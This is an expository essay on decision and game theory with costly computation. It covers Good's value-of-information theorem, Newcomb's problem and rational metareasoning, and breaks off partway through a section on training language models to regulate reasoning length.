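# Game theory with costly computation: when further thinking lowers an agent's payoff

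## How thinking can have a price, and three ways it can leave an agent worse off

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several agents do. Most of it rests on the rarely stated assumption that thinking uses no time or resources. A player in a standard model instantly draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows before acting. In game theory with costly computation, reasoning uses time, energy or money, and players choose how much of it to do. We can then ask when thinking further leaves an agent worse off.

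*Algorithmic Rationality*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2014), opens with a game for one player. The player receives a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1.

The standard theory treats computing as free, so however long the number is, the player should work out the answer and collect $2. That is sensible advice for a short number, but most people would probably take the safe dollar when the number is long, because at some point finding the answer (by buying a powerful enough computer, say) costs more than the one extra dollar at stake. Guessing doesn't help, because an answer beats the safe dollar on average only if the player's chance of being right is greater than 1,001 in 1,002. About 97% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits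 are composite, but a player who always said "composite" would still lose about $27 a game on average.

Primes are not an ideal example, since computers can test even very long numbers quickly. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this in a companion paper on lone decision makers, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), and ask the reader to suppose that the player has no computer. Any other question would also work if it were hard enough for whoever faced it. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised the same difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of pi, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Someone who followed the theory exactly would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but he suspected, without being able to prove it, that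 any such theory would run into paradox.

The wider project goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with a standard of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity of real organisms. Simon called this approach "bounded rationality" in 1957, and the term now covers a large family of theories, including those that count computation against an agent's payoff.

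### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Turocy and von Stengel (2003) introduce the basic terms in *Game Theory*. Each player in a game has a set of strategies. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is an action. In a longer game, it is a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move. Every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which weight each possible payoff by its probability.

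A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing theirs alone. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A pure strategy involves no randomness.

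The game of Chicken illustrates all of this. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The cell in which A swerves and B goes straight is a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver gains by changing course alone. If A went straight, the cars would crash and A would get 0 instead of 1. If B swerved, B would get 3 instead of 4. By symmetry, the cell in which A goes straight and B swerves is also an equilibrium. Mutual swerving is not, because either driver could go straight and get 4 instead of 3. The crash is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could swerve and get 1 instead of 0.

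There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If B swerves with probability q, A expects 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from swerving and 4q from going straight. A will randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/2. The same calculation applies to B, so each driver swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 2, and one meeting in four ends in a crash. They would get 3 each if both swerved, but either could then get 4 by going straight instead.

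A driver in this game can benefit from a commitment, which is a binding restriction on its own later choice. A driver who disables the steering wheel in full view of the other can only go straight. The other driver's best response is then to swerve, and the driver with no steering gets 4. This works only if the other driver learns of it before choosing. A driver who disables the wheel in secret can no longer avoid a crash if the other goes straight.

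A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one step at a time, following a fixed table of rules. With suitable rules, it can carry out any program, and because it works in steps, we can count how much computing a strategy takes. This is why Halpern and Pass have players choose Turing machines rather than the strategies they would choose in an ordinary game.

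### Newcomb's problem

In Chicken each driver tries to anticipate the other. The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which one side does this almost perfectly, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

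Nozick argued that two respectable principles conflict in this case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either there or not, and in both cases taking two boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and agents who take both receive $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

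That conflict arises for an agent who first meets the boxes after the prediction. An agent who hears of the game earlier is in an easier position. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so. Committing, in his sense, means turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box and no longer makes a decision.

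### What a piece of thinking is worth

Deliberation, or computation, is the reasoning that an agent does before it acts. Its gross value is the change in expected payoff that it causes, before anyone subtracts its price. Its net value is what remains afterwards:

net value = gross value − price of the deliberation

In the number game, a player who does not compute takes the safe $1, and a player who computes the answer earns $2, so the gross value of the computation is $1. If renting a computer for the job costs $5, the net value is −$4. This is the simplest way thinking can leave an agent worse off. The computation gives the correct answer and improves the player's choice, but the gain is smaller than the price.

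Artificial intelligence researchers use a similar quantity called the "value of computation", which is the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the computing. Halpern and Pass credit the idea to Eric Horvitz, who introduced it in 1987. *Learning to select computations* (2017) recounts that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the best way to select computations in 1991 as the one that maximises this value. The agent estimates the value from its own beliefs and can get it wrong, which matters for the next kind of loss.

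Computation can also mislead an agent, which does harm even if the computation is free. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made language models reason at increasing length about problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one counting problem, a model had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). By 8,000 tokens it had rechecked the boundary cases and, to correct a supposed overcount, changed its answer to 198.

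In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking. They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it reaches a correct answer but doesn't change the answer, and so wastes only computation. The gross value of thinking is an average over the cases an agent might face, so a single spoiled answer does not make it negative. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the researchers found that five models reached a right answer and then lost it on between 4% and 8% of the questions. All five still scored slightly higher with their reasoning than when they had to answer at once. The harm came from the reasoning after the right answer, which the researchers could locate only because they had an answer key, which the models lacked.

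The remaining way that thinking can leave an agent worse off requires a second agent. Suppose B's car will run on a program, and driver A has a copy and can work out what it will do, with nothing deducted from A's payoff for the computation. B's programmer knows this. Without A's computation, the two would play the mixed equilibrium, for an expected payoff of 2 each. With it, the programmer does best to write a program that always goes straight. A computes that B will go straight, so A's best response is to swerve, for a payoff of 1.

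So A's computation had a gross value of −1, although it was free and gave the right answer. A lost because B responded to A's ability to do it. Cheaper hardware would help the player with the long number, and more reliable reasoning would help the model whose reasoning led it to abandon 220, but neither would help A. A would do better if B's programmer believed that A could not run the program. The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the drivers would have settled on the equilibrium in which A swerves anyway, A lost nothing.

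Newcomb's problem has a somewhat similar structure. An agent whose reasoning leads it to take both boxes will most likely find the opaque one empty, because the predictor foresaw that conclusion. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether this counts against the reasoning or only shows that the predictor rewards people who reason badly.

### Computing is not observing, and a limit on thought is not a limit on action

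An agent deliberates by working out what follows from information it already has, and observes by getting new information. Halpern and Pass illustrate observation in their 2011 paper with an investor who can buy a bond that is sure to pay 1, or a stock that pays 3 with probability 2/3 and loses 4 with probability 1/3. The stock's expected payoff is 2/3, so the investor buys the bond. If the investor could learn beforehand how the stock would do, they would buy it only when it was going to pay 3, and their expected payoff would rise to 7/3. This information is therefore worth 4/3, and the investor cannot get it by calculation because it does not follow from anything they already know.

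In the number game, by contrast, the digits in front of the player fully determine the answer, but the player still does not know it. Standard decision theory can put a value on the investor's news but not on the player's calculation, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

Another example from Halpern and Pass falls between the two. A safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe opens to a combination of 40 binary digits. What should a person pay for the first 20 digits? By the usual measure of the value of information they are worth nothing, because they leave every possible secret as likely as before. But they cut the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. For someone with time to try a million, the chance of opening the safe goes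 from roughly one in a million to certainty. Hearing the digits is an observation, and all of its worth lies in the computing that it saves. (Strictly, trying a combination on a real safe is an observation too; Halpern and Pass count each attempt as a step of computation.)

The difference between looking and thinking matters when other agents are watching. A person can often prove that they haven't looked at something, for instance by showing that an envelope is still sealed. It is much harder for them to prove that they haven't thought about something if they already have everything they need to work it out.

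Restricting an agent's reasoning is different from restricting its actions. The driver with no steering wheel has lost a move, while a driver who cannot run the other car's program still has both moves but cannot fit the choice to what the other car will do. Schwarz's automaton is restricted in both ways, since it can take only one box and does no deciding. In Chicken, restricting A's reasoning alone may be enough to help A, because B's programmer has little to gain from a program that always goes straight if A will never find out about it.

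## Why free and private thinking should never hurt a lone agent

In Chicken, driver A's ability to compute hurt A because B's programmer knew about it. Without a second driver, a free computation should not hurt A. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard reason in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that an agent who can observe something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing at once.

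Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle Good was answering. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about it. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer was criticising the theory that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Under that theory both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why a bettor should prefer the second. Good's practical answer was that a bettor who uses the fuller evidence can expect to win at least as much as one who uses only part of it.

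Others had reached similar results earlier. Frank Ramsey proved one in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved another version in 1954.

### The proof

Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on the hundredth digit of 3 to the power of 1,000. The bet pays $10 if the digit is odd and costs $8 if it is even, and the agent can decline for free. Five of the ten digits are odd, so an agent who hasn't done the calculation gives each outcome an even chance. (For now, treat the digit like a card lying face down.) Betting without knowing the digit is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8, or $1, which is better than declining. An agent who learned the digit before choosing would bet only if it was odd, for an expected payoff of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or $5.

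Working out the digit is therefore worth $4 before costs. If the calculation costs $5, its net value is −$1 and the agent should bet without calculating.

Good's theorem is that the gross value can never be negative. Let P(e) be the probability that the observation has result e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected payoff of act a given that result. The agent's two options are then worth:

choose now: max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

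learn first: Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)

The agent picks one act for all results in the first line, and the best act for each result in the second. Let a\* be the best single act. For each result, the best act is at least as good as a\*, because a\* is still available. Taking the probability-weighted average over results preserves this inequality, so the second line is at least as large as the first. The expectation of a maximum is therefore at least the maximum of the expectations. The second line is strictly larger if some result with positive probability makes another act better than a\*.

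The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state cannot do worse, since the government could always choose the same regime everywhere. Ahmed and Salow also point out that the theorem is only about expected payoffs. A racing tip can be wrong and cost the bettor money, even though listening to it was the better policy.

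### Noise never helps

An unreliable observation can still be worth having. Suppose the agent can do a quick version of the calculation that is sometimes wrong, and knows how often it is wrong. The table shows what the bet is worth in that case.

| Accuracy of the calculation | Expected payoff | Gross value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 90% | $4.10 | $3.10 |
| 60% | $1.40 | $0.40 |
| 55% | $1.00 | $0.00 |

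At 55% accuracy, the calculation is useless because the agent bets whatever the result. When the result is "even", there is still a 45% chance that the digit is odd, which makes the bet worth 10 cents. The calculation's gross value therefore falls to zero, but no lower.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind this pattern. To "garble" a signal is to add noise that is unrelated to the truth. For example, an agent could randomly reverse the result of the 90% calculation 37.5% of the time, which would leave a signal that is right 60% of the time. Anyone with the better signal can garble it this way, so they can do at least as well as they could with the worse one.

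Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) showed that an experiment is at least as useful as any garbled version of it for every decision. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second is equivalent to a garbling of the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving this for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended the result to the rest. Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

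Good's theorem covers the extreme case of garbling, in which the signal gives the agent no information. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) therefore treats the rule that new information never has negative value as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem. Blackwell's theorem applies to one decision maker facing "Nature", and Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) show in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that it no longer holds when other players can react.

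### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is valid, so whenever a free look does harm, one of its premises must have failed.

Thinking is free only if the agent gives up nothing it values, including time and other opportunities. Otherwise the agent can lose more than it gains, as with the $5 calculation. Sometimes the knowledge itself makes the agent worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, which knowing the villain would spoil.

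Costs can also build up over a series of observations that are each free. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms, 1990) describes an agent that can always put off its decision to get another piece of free information. If it always does so, it never acts. The theorem doesn't support this policy, because it only compares choosing now with choosing after the observation.

The agent's beliefs must also be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and the agent must update them by conditioning. After it learns e, its new probability for a hypothesis must equal its old probability for the hypothesis and e together, divided by its old probability for e. It must also expect to update in this way. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who is sure that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would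 do better not to see the result, because it would mislead him.

Ahmed and Salow argue that ordinary eyesight could have the same effect. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A glance narrows the hand's location only to the true position and the one on either side. The person can buy a bet that the position is an odd number, a bet that it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the person gives each bet an even chance of winning and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the person now gives "even" a two-thirds chance and buys that bet, which loses because 53 is odd. A glance leads the person to buy the losing bet at every position, so looking always costs 60 cents.

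This counterexample is open to dispute. Someone who could tell exactly which three positions the glance had left open could work out that the hand was at the middle one, so Ahmed and Salow have to deny that anyone can tell this from a glance. The example also requires the person to give the three positions equal probability. If they gave the middle one 80%, they would buy the winning bet.

The agent must also make good use of what it learns and be able to disregard it. Skyrms's "compulsive loser" updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. A milder failure can also cause a loss. In the digit bet, an agent who had to follow the 55% calculation, betting when it came out "odd" and declining when it came out "even", could expect only 95 cents, 5 cents less than from betting without calculating. The proof requires a\* to remain an option, but this agent can't choose it when the calculation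 comes out "even".

The last condition is that nothing else that matters depends on whether the agent looks. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists a related requirement, act-state independence, meaning that the agent's acts don't alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Looking can also stop being beneficial when other agents are involved. A rival may respond to what an agent knows, as B's programmer did. An agent who treats its own choices as evidence about a predictor may refuse a free look inside Newcomb's opaque box.

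In an example from Schwarz, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes an agent would pick without any information, and puts $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the money went then offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. Without the note, the agent gets the dollar. An agent who reads the note will follow it and can expect 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes that the agent judges acts only by what they cause.) The note is free and fairly reliable, but it lowers the agent's expected payoff because the psychologist had already placed the money based on what the agent would do without it. So for thinking to be safe, it has to be private in the strong sense that nobody has responded to it or to its absence.

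### From evidence to calculation

The theorem is hard to apply to the digit of 3 to the power of 1,000. A coherent agent is logically omniscient, so it is already certain of the digit and gains nothing by calculating it. An agent who gives "odd" a probability of one half violates the coherence rules that the proof relies on. For the theorem to cover computation, the agent must be able to assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to statements that it could in principle prove or refute.

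Skyrms shows that the theorem needs less than full coherence about mathematics. For beliefs that change through thought alone, which Good called "dynamic probability", Skyrms makes only one assumption about how they change, condition M. It requires that the agent's current probability for a statement, given that its thinking will leave it 90% confident of that statement, is 90%, and likewise for every other figure. In other words, the agent trusts the beliefs it will reach by thinking. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes Good's theorem in similar terms, as a Bayesian agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself.

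Condition M implies that the agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with. An agent who is sure that a calculation will convince it that the digit is odd should therefore be convinced already. If the agent's probability for "odd" is p, the bet is worth 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8, and declining is worth 0. On a graph against p, the value of the better option is 0 until p reaches 4/9 and then rises in a straight line. The theorem follows because this graph bends only upwards, so spreading p out around the same average can never lower the average value. For example, an agent at 50% expects $1 if it doesn't think further. If thinking will take it to 90% or 10% with equal chance, it expects $8.20 or nothing, an average of $4.10.

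Ulysses is an agent for whom condition M fails. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't now believe that they would be harmless if he were convinced, so he is right to have himself tied to the mast.

So the theorem carries over to computation for an agent that trusts its own reasoning, but that trust may be misplaced. Suppose an agent believes that its quick calculation is 90% accurate, when it is no better than a coin toss. The agent satisfies condition M and expects $4.10. But it will bet half the time, with an even chance of winning, and average 50 cents, which is half of what it would have averaged by betting without calculating. Misjudging an ordinary instrument causes the same problem, but an agent may have no way to check its own reasoning except with more of the same reasoning.

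Condition M does not explain what the agent's probabilities are about, since there is no possible world in which the digit is different. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) address this by adding what philosophers call "impossible" worlds. Their agent chooses a Turing machine and is uncertain which of many states it is in. Each state specifies the machine's output and running time and whether a given number is prime, but it may specify them incorrectly. In some states a composite number is prime, or a machine that actually runs forever halts after a few steps. If the agent thinks a machine has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time, the states in which it finishes in time have a total probability of two-thirds.

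Without these states, an agent who had already seen the number would face a trivial problem, because for any number, either the program that prints "prime" or the one that prints "not prime" gives the correct answer very fast. The agent's difficulty is that it doesn't know which one to run.

When an agent chooses between programs, the value of help with computing has the same form as the value of any other information. Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information as the expected payoff of the best program chosen after receiving it, minus the expected payoff of the best program chosen before. This is an average of maxima minus a maximum of averages, so by Good's argument it cannot be negative.

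How much the help is worth depends on how well the agent could do without it. In one version of the prime number game, a right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and the agent can compute for about a million steps. If primes and composites are equally likely, the agent may do little better than it would by passing, so learning of a fast and reliable algorithm is worth nearly 9. But if the number is drawn at random, always answering "not prime" earns close to 10, so the algorithm adds very little.

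The model also assigns a value to the first 20 digits of the safe's combination, which had no ordinary information value. A program here is a list of about a million combinations to try. Without the digits, the best list is worth about 95 cents because it is so unlikely to open the safe. Knowing the digits lets the agent choose a list that is sure to work, which is worth $1,000,000. Ordinary decision theory could give the same value if it counted each list as a separate act, which is in effect what the model does.

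Halpern and Pass also give an opposite example. An agent will receive 100 if it guesses a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1 on average. An informant offers to reveal the number if the agent can first find the two large primes whose product the informant sends. This conversation is worth 99 by the ordinary measure, which assumes that computing is free and the agent would therefore factor the product at once. If factoring lowers the agent's payoff, the conversation may be worth nothing.

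## Rational metareasoning: choosing how much to compute

An agent whose thinking uses resources has to decide how much to think. Good's theorem covers only the gross value of thinking, but Good had also considered the resources it uses. He called an agent rational of "Type I" if it follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the effort required. He defined Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace the distinction to a 1952 paper, while Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), take the definition from a 1971 paper.

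Rational metareasoning is an attempt to put Type II rationality into practice. The agent chooses which computations to run, and when to stop, by their expected effect on its payoff minus their cost. In 1968 Good proposed controlling a chess program's search this way, and J. E. Matheson independently had much the same idea that year. Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied the idea to programs that advise doctors. It split the value of a computation into its benefit to the decision and its cost in delay and other resources. When delay is costly, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

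In an intensive-care example from the 1989 paper, a 75-year-old woman suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, she may have a cardiac arrest without one. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice only if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The program can calculate that probability from a large network of medical facts, but this takes time, and treatment does less good the longer it is delayed.

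Partway through the calculation, the program has a range of possible values for the final probability. If the whole range lies above the threshold, finishing cannot change the advice, so the program should recommend the ventilator at once. If the threshold lies inside the range, more computing might change the advice, and the program has to weigh that chance against the delay.

### The value of a computation

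Russell and Wefald applied this reasoning in 1991 to single steps of computation. Suppose an agent with beliefs b is considering a computation c, which will leave it with new beliefs b′. Let V(b′) be what the agent can expect if it deliberates as well as possible from then on, after paying for any further computations. The value of computation is then:

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − cost(c) − max over a of EU(a | b)

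The last term is what the agent would get by acting now. Stopping therefore has a VOC of zero, and the agent should stop when no computation has a positive VOC.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) turned this into a complete "metalevel decision problem". It is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by its own choices and by chance. Here the states are the agent's beliefs given the results of its computations so far. At each state the agent can stop or run another computation, which subtracts c from its payoff. When it stops, it takes the act that looks best and receives that act's expected payoff. The value of a policy is therefore the expected payoff of the final act minus c times N, the number of computations run, averaged over their possible results.

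Hay and colleagues studied simulations, such as a Go program's random play-outs of a game from a given move. Many Go programs chose their simulations with methods designed for slot machines, where a gambler wants to find the best machine without losing much money on the others. But a program loses no more by simulating a bad move than a good one, so these methods give too few simulations to moves that look poor but might turn out well. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they were designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

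The best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, though a single run may exceed this limit. Suppose one act yields 1 with probability 1/2, and another yields 1 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, which the agent thinks equally likely. Each simulation of the second act lowers the agent's payoff by c = 0.005. Knowing the true probability would raise the agent's expected payoff by 1/12, so the best policy runs at most about 17 simulations on average.

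The best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.032. But two simulations in a row cancel out with probability 4/9, so about one run in 660 goes past 16 simulations and lowers the agent's payoff by more than the value of perfect information. Continuing is still optimal in these runs, because the agent can't recover the payoff it has already lost, and when the evidence is level it has as much reason to run a simulation as it had at the start.

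### When looking one step ahead fails

Calculating the value of computation (VOC) exactly requires considering everything the agent might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified this by valuing each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call the resulting policy myopic.

A myopic agent can make serious mistakes. Suppose a safe act is worth 1, and a risky act is worth 4 if two independent checks would both succeed and −3 otherwise. Each check has an even chance of success, and running it reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. With no checks, the risky act has an expected payoff of ¼ × 4 − ¾ × 3 = −1.25, so the agent prefers the safe one. If the agent runs one check and it succeeds, the risky act's expected payoff rises to 0.5, which is still less than 1. If the check fails, the risky act is worth −3. The agent takes the safe act in every case, so running a single check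 only lowers its payoff by 0.2, and a myopic agent never runs one.

| Plan | Expected payoff of the final act | Expected price of checks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One check only | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Both checks, whatever the first shows | 1.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Second check only if the first succeeds | 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The first check has a true VOC of 0.45, because it gives the agent the option of running the second. The myopic agent would skip the first check however small its cost. An agent that looked two steps ahead would accept a cost of up to 0.50 per check.

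The myopic policy errs only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it runs a computation, the best policy would run one too. If running one computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, then continuing to think must also be better than stopping now. *Learning to select computations* adds that the myopic policy is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The example violates this condition, because the first check improves nothing and the second improves a great deal. The same paper describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is hit would be so harmful that one reassuring simulation would not justify leaving people there, though two or more might.

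How often this matters in practice is less clear. Russell and Wefald conceded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues propose a less drastic shortcut, a "blinkered" policy that considers any number of future computations as long as they all concern the same act. It would solve the example above, since both checks concern the risky act. *Learning to select computations* presents another, a method that estimates the VOC from the value of one more computation and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate, and learns from experience how to weight them. On a problem about when to stop thinking and make a prediction, this method did between 7% and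 36% better than the myopic policy at every penalty per computation for which it was worth computing more than once.

### Deciding how long to think takes thinking

Finding the best plan in the table took some thought, which the table leaves out. This omission raises the regress objection to metareasoning. An agent deciding how long to think is already thinking, so if thinking lowers its payoff, it should first decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

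In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object to treating metareasoning as a definition of bounded rationality, though not to using it as a technique. An ordinary agent looks for the policy that maximises its utility U, while a metareasoning agent looks for the one that maximises U − C, where C is the cost of evaluating the policy. But U − C is also a function to maximise, and the theory again assumes that the agent does this perfectly and without using any resources. Including the cost of this second search creates a third problem, which is usually even harder. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own resources for deliberation.

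They prefer to treat deliberation as something that gets interrupted. The agent tries to maximise U, improving its answer until it runs out of resources at a moment it didn't foresee. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had traded utility against the resources it used. In their model, the agent begins with some tendency towards each option, and deliberation uses more resources the further it shifts those tendencies. This avoids the regress, but it leaves out the question metareasoning was meant to answer, which is when the agent ought to stop deliberating.

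Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* (2017) raises a more basic puzzle, which seems to imply that nobody should ever calculate. Someone at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate which is better. After calculating, they will go left or right, which they could have done without calculating. Suppose going left has an expected utility of 5, going right has 3, and calculating lowers utility by 1. Calculating first is then worth at most 4, while going left immediately is worth 5.

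The argument assumes that the result of the calculation doesn't depend on how the world is, because the person's own probabilities and utilities already determine it. Schwarz accepts the conclusion for a logically omniscient agent. But an agent with a reason to calculate can't be logically omniscient, and expected utility may not be the right standard for such an agent.

Metalevel decision problems avoid the puzzle by dropping the independence assumption. In the example with two checks, the agent doesn't know whether a check will succeed and believes that success is correlated with a high payoff from the risky act. Computing is then worth more than acting at once, for the same reason that looking can be.

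Schwarz also considers the reply that calculating is a way of deciding, and that we should compare it with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, rather than with going left. He doubts this because choosing a way of deciding would seem to require a way of making that choice, which starts a regress. If the regress can stop somewhere, it could stop at the beginning, with the person just going left. I think this objection is right, though limited, and Hay and colleagues do include stopping in the same set of options as the computations.

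Their model doesn't count the work of updating beliefs, comparing acts and finding the best policy, and that last step can be very hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm studied agents with a fixed amount of time to think. In one example, a newspaper company has until 5 am to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each. Dividing up the time is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

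In another example, a robot can test three sites for gold, silver or copper before digging at one. Choosing which site to test first is at least as hard as the newspaper's problem, even if each site allows only one test. Choosing tests to find out what state the world is in can be harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning, and they left open the case where an agent can think for as long as it likes but thinking lowers its payoff. They also note that the newspaper's problem becomes easy if the returns to thinking always diminish, the condition under which the myopic policy works.

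### Cheap rules and good programs

One reply to the regress is that an agent only needs a stopping rule that saves more computation than it uses, not perfect metareasoning. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none because it uses so much computation, while a little metareasoning can do better than both.

For example, Hay and colleagues built a Go program that stopped simulating when a quick estimate of the value of another simulation fell below a constant, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. They had found a suitable constant beforehand by running trial games. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method. The regress did no harm because the program applied its stopping rule without computing whether the rule was worth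 applying.

Russell and Subramanian give a more general reply. They argue that Good's Type II rationality asks for the best deliberation in each decision, which no real program may be able to deliver. They propose judging the program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments it will face:

best program = argmax over programs l that machine M can run of V(l, M, E)

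Here V is the expected utility of the outcome when M runs l in the environments E. Time the program spends on metareasoning is part of its run, so a program that takes too long to decide how long to think gets a lower score. V therefore needs no separate penalty for metareasoning, and there is no further level of reasoning to account for.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time under tournament rules. Some program that fits in the computer's memory must still have the best expected results under those rules, even if nobody knows which one.

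Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts mail and must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has one procedure that takes 5 seconds and gives a result worth 0.5, and another that takes 7 seconds and gives a result worth 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should run the slower procedure. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slower procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.21 on average, while the faster one has a 50% chance and is worth 0.25. The designer can work this out once, so the machine spends no time choosing a procedure.

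Someone still has to find the program, which may be harder than any decision the program will make. Under bounded optimality, the designer does this work instead of the agent, and the result can be reused for every letter the machine sorts. This helps much less when an agent faces an unfamiliar problem only once and has no designer to consult.

### Training language models to think less about easy questions

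Training is one way to search for such a program. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used a version of the VOC to teach language models when to reason at length. They had a model write several chains of reasoning for each question and gave each chain a score:

score = log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

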